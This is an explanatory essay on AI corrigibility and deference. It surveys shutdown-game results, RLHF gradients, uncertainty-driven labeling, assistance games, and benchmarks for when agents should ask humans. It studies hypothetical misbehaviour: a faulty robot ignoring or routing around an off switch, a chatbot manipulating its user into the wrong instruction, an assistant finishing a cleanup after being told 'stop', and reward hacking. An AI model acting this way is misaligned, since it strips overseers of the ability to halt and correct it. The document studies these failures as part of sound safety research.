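An agent can be uncertain and update on everything people tell it, yet still have no reason to obey them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a game in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or –50. The human knows the risky action's value and recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

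In one game out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of those games, or 5% of the total, the action is really worth –50, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The remaining games can't yield more than 2 points each, so the human's average score is negative with any strategy. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because the faulty robot's reward function gives it no reason to obey.

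Carey then changes the robot's code so that it always shuts down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe action and order shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which yields an average of 0.9 points. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down. One method instead offers the robot exactly the reward it would have received otherwise, but then its choice depends on whether avoiding the button has some trivial drawback or benefit.

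Carey concludes that the button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the robot's actions. The robot should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks an assistance game could include such a module, so he objects only to relying on uncertainty alone.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. At each step the human gives an order, and the robot uses all the orders so far to infer what the human wants before deciding whether to follow the latest one. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the best robot of this kind does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only orders that are best for the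 human. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

In simulations where the robot's model left out some features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model instead included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

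They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first several orders unconditionally and checks whether its own method would have followed each order if given only that one. It nearly always should have, so if it often wouldn't have, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, a ten-order trial period helped robots with missing features and didn't harm those with complete models. Carey points out that a related check can miss deeper errors. If a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it may predict the human's choices perfectly during the trial and then carry out the bad action every time.

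### The doubt that data can't remove

The obedience of these robots declines much like the query rate of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which goes to zero as the agent learns. But the pessimistic agent's guarantee about unprecedented events doesn't depend on how often it queries the mentor, so it doesn't become less safe in that respect when it stops asking.

The guarantee comes from the pessimistic copy of the true world, in which all reward stops once the event happens. The agent stops making queries prompted by the mentor's chance of doing much better than it, but the doubt that the copy represents remains because only the event itself could resolve it.

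Disabling the off switch for the first time is an event of this kind. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the agent is unlikely ever to do this without the mentor, however sure it is about everything else. This is an advantage over an agent that defers only until it has learned what people want. But if the mentor has already disabled the switch, perhaps for maintenance, the theorem doesn't apply to later occasions. It also applies only to the final step toward the event, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept every correction a person offers.

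### Making deference an aim of its own

An agent can accept correction without being in doubt. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a dog that picks up something disgusting and drops it when its owner asks. The dog would still rather eat it, and Thorstad explains its behavior by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. He also argues that the usual argument that AI systems will resist shutdown needs further assumptions about their goals, since staying on may serve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes.

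The three conditions that Carey and Everitt set, obedience, vigilance and caution, don't involve doubt either. Together they make up what the two researchers call shutdown instructability. They prove that an agent that meets all three benefits the human on average, or at least does no harm:

1. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human asks for shutdown.
2. The agent obeys, so on average the human does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down.
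3. Because the agent is cautious, always shutting down is at least as good as the neutral baseline, so the agent's actual behavior is too.

They contrast this with an agent that correctly works out when it should shut down. In their chatbot example, the agent manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, infers what the user really wants and does the opposite of the instruction. It shuts down whenever it should, but a user who changed their mind and just wanted to be obeyed would have no control over it. An agent that obeys and keeps the human vigilant leaves the human no worse off than shutdown would, even after such a change of mind, as long as the change doesn't make the human less vigilant.

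Carey and Everitt also identify conditions under which uncertainty about human values leads an agent to obey. The agent must be cautious, control its own shutdown, shut down whenever it should and not shut down every time. Even then, they prove only a weaker form of obedience, which covers requests a vigilant human would make but not every possible request.

Their full definition also requires constant supervision and a human who is vigilant with probability one. It defines vigilance and caution in terms of the human's true utility function, but a developer who knew that function could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions. As partial substitutes, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, and favoring actions with small or reversible effects.

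In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives the agent five separate utility functions, called heads, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, and –1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding large or irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with the weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. If the task can add or subtract at most 10 points, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions in the most favorable case. When the assistant is 99% sure about old_runs and the user errs 5% of the time, deleting it immediately gains 0.4 points on the task and loses 86 on deference. The assistant therefore waits, as it would at any level of confidence.

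This requires approval for every action, even when nobody has any doubt about it. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to make agents perform much worse, and constant requests for approval would do that. Approval is also useful only if the human gives it carefully. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits the human on average depends on assuming that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is acceptable. Carey and Everitt make similar assumptions.

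For a single decision, the bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors in the learned heads and in the agent's planning. The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker and offers little assurance. It requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor. Adding up the weights shows that this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/11, so a reward one step ahead counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. Larger weights don't help, because the quantity grows in proportion to them. Even with such a low discount factor, the bound multiplies the errors by more than 2.5 billion after ten rounds, though an agent might behave much better than the bound suggests.

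### What labels could add

Uncertainty-driven labeling could teach a reward model how people want a system to respond to correction. Suppose a user types "stop" during a file cleanup. In one transcript the assistant stops, and in the other it finishes the last few files because it is nearly done. If the reward models disagree about which response is better, the pipeline sends the pair to a labeler, who can settle the question before training rewards the wrong one.

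Once the reward models agree on a comparison, the pipeline requests human labels for other comparisons instead, even if the models agree that finishing the task is better than stopping when asked. A developer who wanted reliable coverage of stop requests would have to reserve labels for them regardless of uncertainty, and include cases where the assistant is right and the user is mistaken. Without those cases, the labels might teach the assistant to stop only when it has reason to think it is wrong.

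A reward model trained on correct labels could still weigh stopping against other considerations. If it adds 2 points for stopping when told and 3 for finishing the task, finishing scores higher. Nayebi criticizes ordinary preference training for merging everything into one score in this way, and would use that score only for the task, the lowest of the five priorities. Labels could help train the other heads too, but someone would have to define those heads and rank them. The guarantee also requires the combined estimate to be close to the truth in every possible situation, which selecting comparisons by disagreement can't ensure.

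Developers have to build and protect a working off switch and a way for people to retrain the system, because no choice of comparisons can provide either. Both controls have to work even when the reward model is confidently wrong.

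## What the trained model inherits

Suppose a pipeline sends 10,000 comparisons to people to label because its reward models disagree about them, then trains a policy on the results. The policy that users talk to can defer to people only if training changed its weights in a way that makes it defer.

### From a query to the weights

In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights move along the policy gradient. Without the KL penalty, this is

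$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move that way. The formula has no term for queries to a labeler. The pipeline issues those queries, so they aren't among the policy's responses, and there is no probability of querying for training to raise.

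The loss in direct preference optimization contains no query either. It includes the prompt, the two responses and the labeler's choice, but not the reason the pipeline picked that pair.

If two developers train on the same 10,000 labeled comparisons with the same code, order and random seeds, they get identical policies, even if one collected the comparisons where an ensemble disagreed and the other drew them at random. How a pipeline selects comparisons can therefore affect the policy only through which comparisons it collects and when.

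The coding assistant and the unexplained folder show what a label does pass on. Suppose the assistant currently deletes such folders 60% of the time, leaves them alone 30% of the time and asks about them 10% of the time. The reward models disagree about deletion, and their average score for it is 1. The pipeline queries a labeler, who rejects deletion, and after retraining the score is –1. If the policy simply chooses among three responses, the push on each one is its probability times the gap between its score and the average score:

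| Response | Probability | Score before the label | Push before | Score after the label | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.12 | –1.0 | –0.36 |
| Leave it alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | –0.09 | 0.5 | +0.27 |
| Ask the user | 0.1 | 0.5 | –0.03 | 0.5 | +0.09 |

Because of the label, training now pushes the assistant away from deletion. But it pushes three times as strongly toward leaving the folder alone as toward asking, only because the assistant already left it alone three times as often as it asked. Training for longer doesn't fix this. With a KL penalty, two responses with equal scores keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. If that ratio was also three to one and deletion disappeared, the assistant would leave the folder alone 75% of the time and ask 25% of the time. The assistant will learn to prefer asking only if asking scores higher than leaving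 the folder alone.

### What stays behind at release

Developers normally release the policy without the reward model, so no ensemble is running when the assistant finds old_runs. The policy may have some uncertainty of its own, but that uncertainty didn't trigger the queries during training.

A developer could keep the ensemble and have it check each response before the user sees it. In the design by Asghari and colleagues, 100 reward-model variants share one large network, so a check would take about as much compute as running one reward model. This safeguard would be separate from the policy, so anyone who ran the policy's weights without the ensemble would lose it.

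The KL penalty applies only during training. It leaves the policy near the reference policy on the training prompts, and the policy will probably stay near it on similar prompts because its weights don't change by themselves. Prompts that never appear in training contribute neither reward nor penalty, so the policy's distance from the reference policy on them depends on how the network generalizes. If the training prompts were mostly single questions, the penalty never applied to a context like the one a coding assistant builds up over three hours, with thousands of lines of its own earlier output. A customer who trains the model further can move it any distance from the reference policy unless they add their own penalty.

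### Learning the reward first, or asking while acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) sets out this difference in general terms. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained it on the podcast TalkRL. A reward learning system has one module that works out what people want and another that acts on the result. An assisting system, like the robot in an assistance game, combines the two, so asking a question is an action like any other. It learns about the human's goal because learning helps it act.

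Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and the robot can't reach her, so it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. The assisting robot plans to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her, and then add the filling. To put times on this, suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, and Alice gets home in an hour:

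| Plan | Pie ready in | Chance of the right filling |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and start baking | 2 hours | 1 in 3 |
| Learn what Alice wants, then bake | 3 hours | Certain |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | 2 hours | Certain |

A two-module robot can't form the last plan because the module that bakes has no way to ask the human questions. If the learning module passed on every possibility and its probability, the baking module could choose more cautiously, but it still couldn't find out more. Shah says that assistance is equivalent to reward learning when all the communication happens in one phase and all the action in the next. Reward learning therefore lacks the ability to get information from the human while acting.

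Preference training has the two-module structure. A reward model could learn from labels which filling most people prefer, but Alice's choice tonight isn't in the dataset. Collecting new labels between rounds of training doesn't change this. Shah and his co-authors considered a common suggestion, a robot that alternates between ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting, and concluded that it doesn't work either. The two modules still don't communicate, so the robot can't make a plan that depends on an answer it expects to get later.

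A separate learning module also can't tell which questions matter. Shah imagines a household robot that asks when its owner likes dinner, then what color to paint the house, and then where to hide if aliens arrive from Mars. All three answers are relevant to the owner's reward function, but an assisting robot would leave the last question until it had some reason to expect aliens. It can also learn without asking, so if it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

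Preference training can also produce systems other than the two-module kind. Shah separates how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and says that human feedback can train systems of either kind. A language model trained on labels could use each conversation to find out what the user wants, if the labels rewarded that. CHAI (2020), a research center at Berkeley, says a key feature of its approach is that preference information flows from human to machine "at runtime". Labels collected before release can't supply that information, though they could help train the model to seek it.

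The assisting design also has problems. Shah's paper analyzes ideal agents and doesn't say how to build them. An ideal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update all those probabilities as it watches her, which takes far too much computation for any realistic list. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* adds that the original theory assumes people know their own reward function, which they don't.

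### An assistant that learns while it builds

Laidlaw and colleagues showed that the computation is manageable in at least one large problem. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with over $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. The two players share a reward, which rises by 1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by 1 each time either does so incorrectly.

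An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped the simulated builder. It didn't know the plan, so early in training it mostly placed wrong blocks and learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One network estimates the hidden plan, predicts the person's next move, proposes actions and estimates how well the task is going. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to look ahead and choose actions, and the network then learns to imitate those choices.

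Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others. A pretrained one had learned to predict human building moves, and a fine-tuned one had also imitated an expert human helper. All three worked with the same simulated human on houses that weren't in the training data:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 |
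| Fine-tuned on an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The pretrained assistant acted only when it was confident about the human's next move. When it was uncertain, it did nothing, which is safe but doesn't help the human.

In a test without the search, the assistant used only the actions that its network proposed and built 27.3% of the house, compared with 27.0% with the search. Training had put the helpful behavior into the weights. The network that had learned to estimate the human's goal also chose the actions, so the assistant performed as well without the search.

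Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too tall, but when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

That is correction during use, which is closer to what the theory of mentor deference requires than a label collected in training is. But the assistant treats a broken block as evidence about the plan, so it has the same weakness as the robot in the off-switch game and might keep building if it were sure enough that the walls should be tall. It also can't ask the human questions. It can only move, place a block, break one or do nothing, and it learns by watching. The experiment doesn't show that assistance games beat preference training, because it has no full comparison with RLHF.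 Laidlaw and colleagues left one out partly because labelers would have had to judge single moves, and it's unclear whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

Small changes to the reward could undo the cooperation. The researchers also tried rewarding the standard method's assistant only for the blocks it placed, which reduced the noise in training. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

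A smaller and older experiment did produce questions. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two agents, a principal and an assistant, to collect one of two kinds of object on a small grid. Only the principal knew which kind, and the agents could communicate only by moving. The assistant learned to seek information, and in some tasks to ask explicitly. In a version where every move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4 points, the pair averaged 3.6 points, against 1.2 for the principal alone and 4.0 with an assistant that knew the target from the start. With an assistant that had no memory, and so couldn't use what the principal had done earlier, the average was only 2.0. When people took the principal's place, they scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it.

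These assistants could learn to ask because asking was one of their own actions. A question took time but improved the reward at the end of the task, so training could credit it for the improvement. Training never credits a query this way when a labeling pipeline makes it on the policy's behalf.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient algorithms for repeated assistance in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure failure by the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight.

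Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how this training would work for language models. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and a third model would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions whenever the task didn't fit into one message. The assistant's quality would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real ones. The Minecraft team had to try eight models of human behavior to find a good one, even though it had recordings of real players.

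### Better labels on hard cases

Preference training might still produce some deference indirectly, if labels on difficult comparisons teach the policy to recognize difficulty. But a label records only which response a person preferred. Once people have labeled enough Swahili comparisons, the reward models agree about Swahili, and the policy learns to write the Swahili responses people prefer. The final scores don't show that these cases were once uncertain. This helps users who write in Swahili, but it doesn't teach the policy what to do in the next language that nobody has labeled.

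When labelers split evenly, as with the ibuprofen question, the two responses end up with equal scores, so training doesn't push the policy toward either one. The policy won't start asking whether the user wants a detailed or a short answer unless one of the compared responses asked this.

Uncertainty-driven selection could help if responses that ask the user a question were rare. Suppose 1% of candidate pairs compare a response that asks with one that guesses, and the reward models disagree about most of these pairs because they were trained on so few. With 1,000 labels, random selection would collect about ten of them, while selection by disagreement might collect a hundred. The policy would then get a much clearer signal about asking, but that signal could encourage or discourage it, depending on whether labelers like the questions.

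### When labelers judge a question

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training discourages clarifying questions because labelers compare single responses. Suppose users ask for a shorter version of a report, and 60% want a paragraph while 40% want a full page. The right length scores 1, the wrong length scores 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1 for the delay. Over the whole conversation, guessing a paragraph scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0.9.

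A labeler who sees only the next message compares a finished paragraph with a question. Suppose 60% of labelers wanted that paragraph and choose it, while the other 40% prefer the question. The Bradley-Terry model gives guessing a reward advantage of 0.41. With a KL penalty weight of 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of guessing over asking by $e^{0.41/0.02}$, or several hundred million. The policy would almost never ask, even though labelers only mildly preferred the guess and asking was actually better.

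Labelers who prefer any response that opens with a doubt or a question could cause the opposite problem, because the policy can earn the extra reward by opening that way every time, even when the request is clear. To connect asking with uncertainty, labelers would have to prefer the question when the request is unclear and the direct answer when it's clear. But they can only judge whether a request is unclear to them, not whether it's unclear to the model. A labeler who knows that old_runs contains temporary files may mark down a question that the assistant had good reason to ask.

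Showing labelers the rest of the conversation would help with the first problem, because they could see what the question led to. But they would have to read more for each comparison, so the same money would buy fewer labels.

### Penalties for uncertain reward

Developers can also use the reward model's uncertainty while they train the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reduces the weight of a reward when the members of an ensemble disagree about an action's value or when annotators disagree about its reward. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this cut the number of times an agent exploited a faulty reward by up to 93.6%. Safety violations stayed near zero when the annotations had 10 to 30% noise. The annotators were synthetic, and none of the agents was a language model.

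A penalty of this kind teaches the policy to avoid doubtful actions, which may or may not include asking about them. Suppose three reward models score what the assistant could do about old_runs, and the pipeline subtracts one standard deviation from the average:

| Response | Average score | Standard deviation | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 1.0 | 1.2 | –0.2 |
| Leave it alone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
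| Ask, with few labels on questions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ask, with many labels on questions | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, the assistant deletes the folder. With it, the assistant leaves the folder alone if the reward models were trained on few labels for questions, because their scores for asking are uncertain too. It asks only if the reward models can predict from earlier labels, with little uncertainty, that people like being asked. A developer who wants this method to produce questions should therefore collect plenty of labels on questions first.

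Under the penalty, disagreement among annotators is also a reason for caution. That makes sense for an action that half of them consider harmful. But when people just want different things, the best response may be to ask the user what they want, and lowering the reward for every possible answer doesn't by itself train the policy to ask.

The method assumes that larger reward errors come with more uncertainty, so it would not help with the invented reference, which all three reward models confidently scored higher. The policy also learns what to avoid from situations in training, and when it later encounters an unfamiliar one, there is no ensemble to lower the score.

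### What a model knows about its own training

A language model might also learn from its training text how its developers trained it. If the text says that they consulted people whenever the reward models disagreed, the model could describe the procedure accurately when a user asks. This is an exception to the argument about the two developers with identical datasets, because here the selection rule appears in the text.

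However, a model may be able to describe a practice without following it. "Our pipeline asks people when it is unsure" describes what the developers do. To act on it, the model would have to infer that it should do the same, detect its own uncertainty about old_runs, and stop before deleting anything. It could just as easily infer that people have already settled the hard cases and that it can go ahead. A document containing the sentence "this assistant asks before it deletes files it can't identify" would give the model a much more direct example to imitate, but the behavior would then come from a rule the developer wrote down and trained the model on, not from uncertainty-driven labeling.

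A test would have to distinguish knowing about the labeling procedure from adopting its practice of asking humans when uncertain. One copy of a model could read documents about the procedure, a second could read equally long documents about something else, and a third could read documents that say the assistant asks when uncertain. If the first copy could explain the procedure but asked no more often than the second, it would have learned about the practice without adopting it.

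### Calibration after preference training

A model meant to ask humans when it is unsure needs a usable measure of its own uncertainty. It could use the probability it assigns to its answers, but preference training can make that probability less reliable. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but the match was worse after further training that included RLHF.

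The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers well-calibrated probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reward model scores the likelier answer 0.1 points higher. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the trained policy gives that answer a probability of 99.7%. Its top answer is the same as before and is right just as often, but the policy now looks almost certain. If the reward model had scored the other answer 0.1 points higher, perhaps because it was more pleasantly worded, the probability of the originally likelier answer would have fallen to 1.5%.

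After training, the probabilities mix what the model took to be true with what labelers liked. A developer who still has the reference policy can compare its probabilities with the trained model's, but the trained probabilities alone don't show how much each influence contributed. A threshold such as "ask when confidence is below 90%" would have triggered a question before this training but not afterwards.

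What the model writes about its confidence is a separate matter. "I'm about 70% sure" is part of the response, so labelers can reward or punish it like any other phrase. Labelers who check whether the answer was correct can teach the model to use such phrases accurately, but if they mostly respond to the tone, the model will learn whichever tone they prefer.

Even good calibration wouldn't be enough for deference. A model can correctly estimate a 60% chance that it is right about old_runs and delete the folder anyway, because 60% is better than half. It also has to treat asking a human as an available action, and one worth the trouble when a mistake would be serious.

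### A direct test

An experiment could measure whether uncertainty-driven labeling makes the resulting model more likely to ask. It would start with one base model, a budget of, say, 20,000 human labels, and three ways to choose the comparisons:

1. Random: people label pairs drawn at random.
2. Uncertain: people label the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.
3. Matched: people label random pairs with the same mix of topics and response lengths as the uncertain group.

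Everything else would stay the same, including the penalty weight and the amount of training. The matched group is necessary because uncertain pairs may contain more medical questions or file operations, and a model might ask more often just because it saw more of those.

In the first version, the researchers would remove every pair in which either response asks the user a question, so that no label could directly reward or punish asking one. In the second version, they would keep those pairs.

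The finished models would then work on new tasks in which they could stop and consult a person for a small penalty. Each task would have a clear form, in which the user mentions that old_runs is scratch output, and an unclear form, in which the user doesn't. The score would be how much more often the model asks in the unclear form. A model that asks half the time in both forms scores zero, because it hasn't connected asking with uncertainty. One that asks in 40% of unclear tasks and 10% of clear ones scores 30 points. Some tasks should also involve mistakes that the reward models made confidently, since uncertainty-driven labeling is most likely to miss those.

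The researchers would need about 1,400 unclear tasks per group to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in how often models ask on such tasks, by the usual standards of statistical power. They would also need several training runs per group, because runs with different random seeds can produce models that ask at different rates, and adding tasks doesn't reduce that variation.

If the gradient argument is right, the groups should differ little in the first version, because nothing in it rewards asking questions. If the uncertain group still asked more selectively than both others, the model would have learned something about its own uncertainty from labels on hard cases, which would be surprising and useful. If it asked more selectively than the random group but not the other, the mix of topics would more likely explain the difference. If the advantage appeared only in the second version, the model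 would have learned to ask questions from the labels on them, and a developer could collect such labels deliberately without measuring uncertainty.

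## Models trained to ask, and how deployed models behave

An ask action lets a model stop and consult a person while it works. Training can reward the model for questions it asks this way, but can't credit it for a labeling pipeline's queries. The model then needs some way to tell when a question is worth the interruption.

### The price of a question

A cost-sensitive agent asks when

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{model}}] > \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{expert}}] + c$$

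Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss from the best action the model can take alone, $L_{\text{expert}}$ is the loss if the expert decides, and $c$ is the added loss from asking. The model has to estimate all three.

Suppose the coding assistant finds old_runs and measures losses in minutes of the user's time. Deleting the only copy of three months of measurements costs 30,000 minutes, leaving a folder of leftovers in place costs 5, and answering a question costs 1. When asked, the user mistakenly approves the deletion of real measurements one time in a thousand. The expected losses are then:

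| Chance that the folder holds the measurements | Delete | Leave alone | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 5 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 5 | 1 |

The assistant should ask in the first two rows, even though in the second it is 99.9% sure that the folder holds leftovers. If it is only 50% sure which color the user wants for a chart, and a wrong guess takes a minute to fix, guessing wastes half a minute on average, which is too little to justify asking. A threshold such as "ask when confidence is below 90%" gets both cases wrong, because the assistant would ask about the color but not about the folder.

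Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent makes a similar comparison, but it assumes the worst case when valuing its own policy and adds a random number in place of the cost-sensitive rule's cost. The cost-sensitive rule has no such caution, so an assistant that believes the chance is 1 in a million when it is really 1 in 100 will delete the folder without asking. An agent following the rule also stops asking once it expects to do well enough alone, which is where the problem of fully updated deference begins.

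In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues used a simple image task to show how an agent can learn to ask for help. They gave the agent pictures of handwritten digits and eleven actions. Ten of the actions named a digit and earned 1 point if correct. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earned 0.25 points. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, where none of the ten digits is right.

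An ordinary agent estimates the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It asked for help on about 2% of the clothing pictures, because it nearly always estimated a high reward for some digit. The cautious agent trained many networks to predict rewards, drew 20 at a time and improved its policy against whichever of the 20 predicted the lowest reward for that policy. All the networks predicted a reward of 0.25 for asking, but their predictions for the digits varied on unfamiliar pictures, so asking had the highest worst-case reward. This agent asked on 89% of clothing pictures, 68% of letters and 2% of real digits. The letters it didn't ask about included "o" and "s", which look like 0 and 5.

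These rates come from a version that planned for one picture at a time. When the same method had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, the rate fell to 29%. In both versions, choosing "help" only returned a fixed reward, and no human responded.

### Asking after passing the coin

Developers can add an ask action to an agent after training by computing an uncertainty score at each step and having the agent call for help when the score is high. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent jumped over it and kept running right. The agent had learned the wrong goal, which matched the right one during training, a failure known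 as goal misgeneralization.

The mentor was a second agent trained on the test levels, which chose the action whenever the first agent asked. Trinh and colleagues tried five uncertainty scores on 1,000 levels. All five came from the agent's own action choices:

- the probability of its likeliest action
- the highest logit, which is a raw score before conversion to a probability
- the probability of the action it had actually picked
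- the logit of that action
- the entropy of all its action probabilities

Asking based on any of the five scores worked better than never asking, but significantly worse than asking at random equally often. The five scores did not differ significantly from one another.

The agent asked for help too late. It rarely asked when it met the coin mid-level, and made most of its requests at the far right wall, where it had always found the coin before. Its action probabilities could show that it didn't know which way to move, but not that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Asking at random spread the requests over the whole level, so the mentor could often steer the agent before it passed the coin.

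Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unfamiliar situations directly, using an anomaly detector trained on the agent's observations from the original levels. The detector barely improved on the five scores when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. When applied to the agent's internal features, it did about as well as asking at random, and its requests were still unrelated to the coin's appearance in the middle.

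To find out how much better asking could get, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which developers usually can't do. The controller given the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Both far outperformed random asking, but the second did so without locating the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, since the agent never needed to detect it to earn the reward. If so, no uncertainty score calculated from those features alone could have indicated when to ask about it.

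### Deferring to a larger model

Language agents can use the same arrangement, and the mentor can be another language model. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small language model chooses actions by default in text-based tasks such as finding and moving household objects. If its uncertainty about an action exceeds a threshold, a larger model chooses instead.

As in Cohen and Hutter's design, Piatrashyn and colleagues' system sends a query before acting and uses the answer as its action, but no person takes part. They contrast their method with earlier work that deferred to a human, and describe their system as fully autonomous. A person supervising it would see none of the uncertain decisions.

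They measured uncertainty from the probabilities the small model assigned to the words it wrote. To see where this worked best, they collected 2,411 steps and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judge which were mistakes. Uncertainty in the words that named the action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty in the reasoning before it. The best measure rated a mistaken step as more uncertain than a correct one only 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

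On household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone. When it handed uncertain decisions to GPT-5.2, the success rate rose to 80.8%, about as good as GPT-5.2 acting alone (78.3%). Across the experiments, deferring about 15% of decisions could match the large model's performance. But random deferral, set to call GPT-5.2 about as often, reached 77.0%, so most of the gain in this comparison came from consulting a better model. Deferring based on uncertainty added 3.8 points, some of which could be chance, given standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points on the two results.

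It is harder to decide when to ask for help in long tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that accurate confidence at each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose two agents are each right on 99% of steps and accurately report 99% confidence at each one. If the first agent's errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time. If the second agent's errors are all concentrated in 1% of runs, it does so 99% of the time. The same confidence at each step could justify asking for help in the first case and carrying on in the second.

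In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run. Lin, Lan and colleagues separate the chance of failure from what they call the intervention advantage, which is how much difference stepping in would make. For example, an agent that will fail whatever anyone tells it gains nothing by asking a question.

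### A benchmark with missing information

Ordinary coding benchmarks give no credit for asking. They supply a complete specification and score the result, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement and gets lucky scores as well as one that checks. Trinh later worked with a team at Scale AI on a benchmark that makes asking necessary. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 150 software tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks, and had human annotators put three to five gaps, called blockers, into each:

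- Missing information makes up 42% of the blockers. For example, a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but no document defines "quick".
- Ambiguous requests make up 36%. A query about countries in the Middle East depends on which countries the user includes.
- Contradictions make up 22%. One request asks for statistics on northern California schools and then names schools in southern California.

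Each blocker has one exact answer, which the agent can't guess or find in its files. The agent discovers most blockers only while working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had only the text of the database tasks and no access to the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

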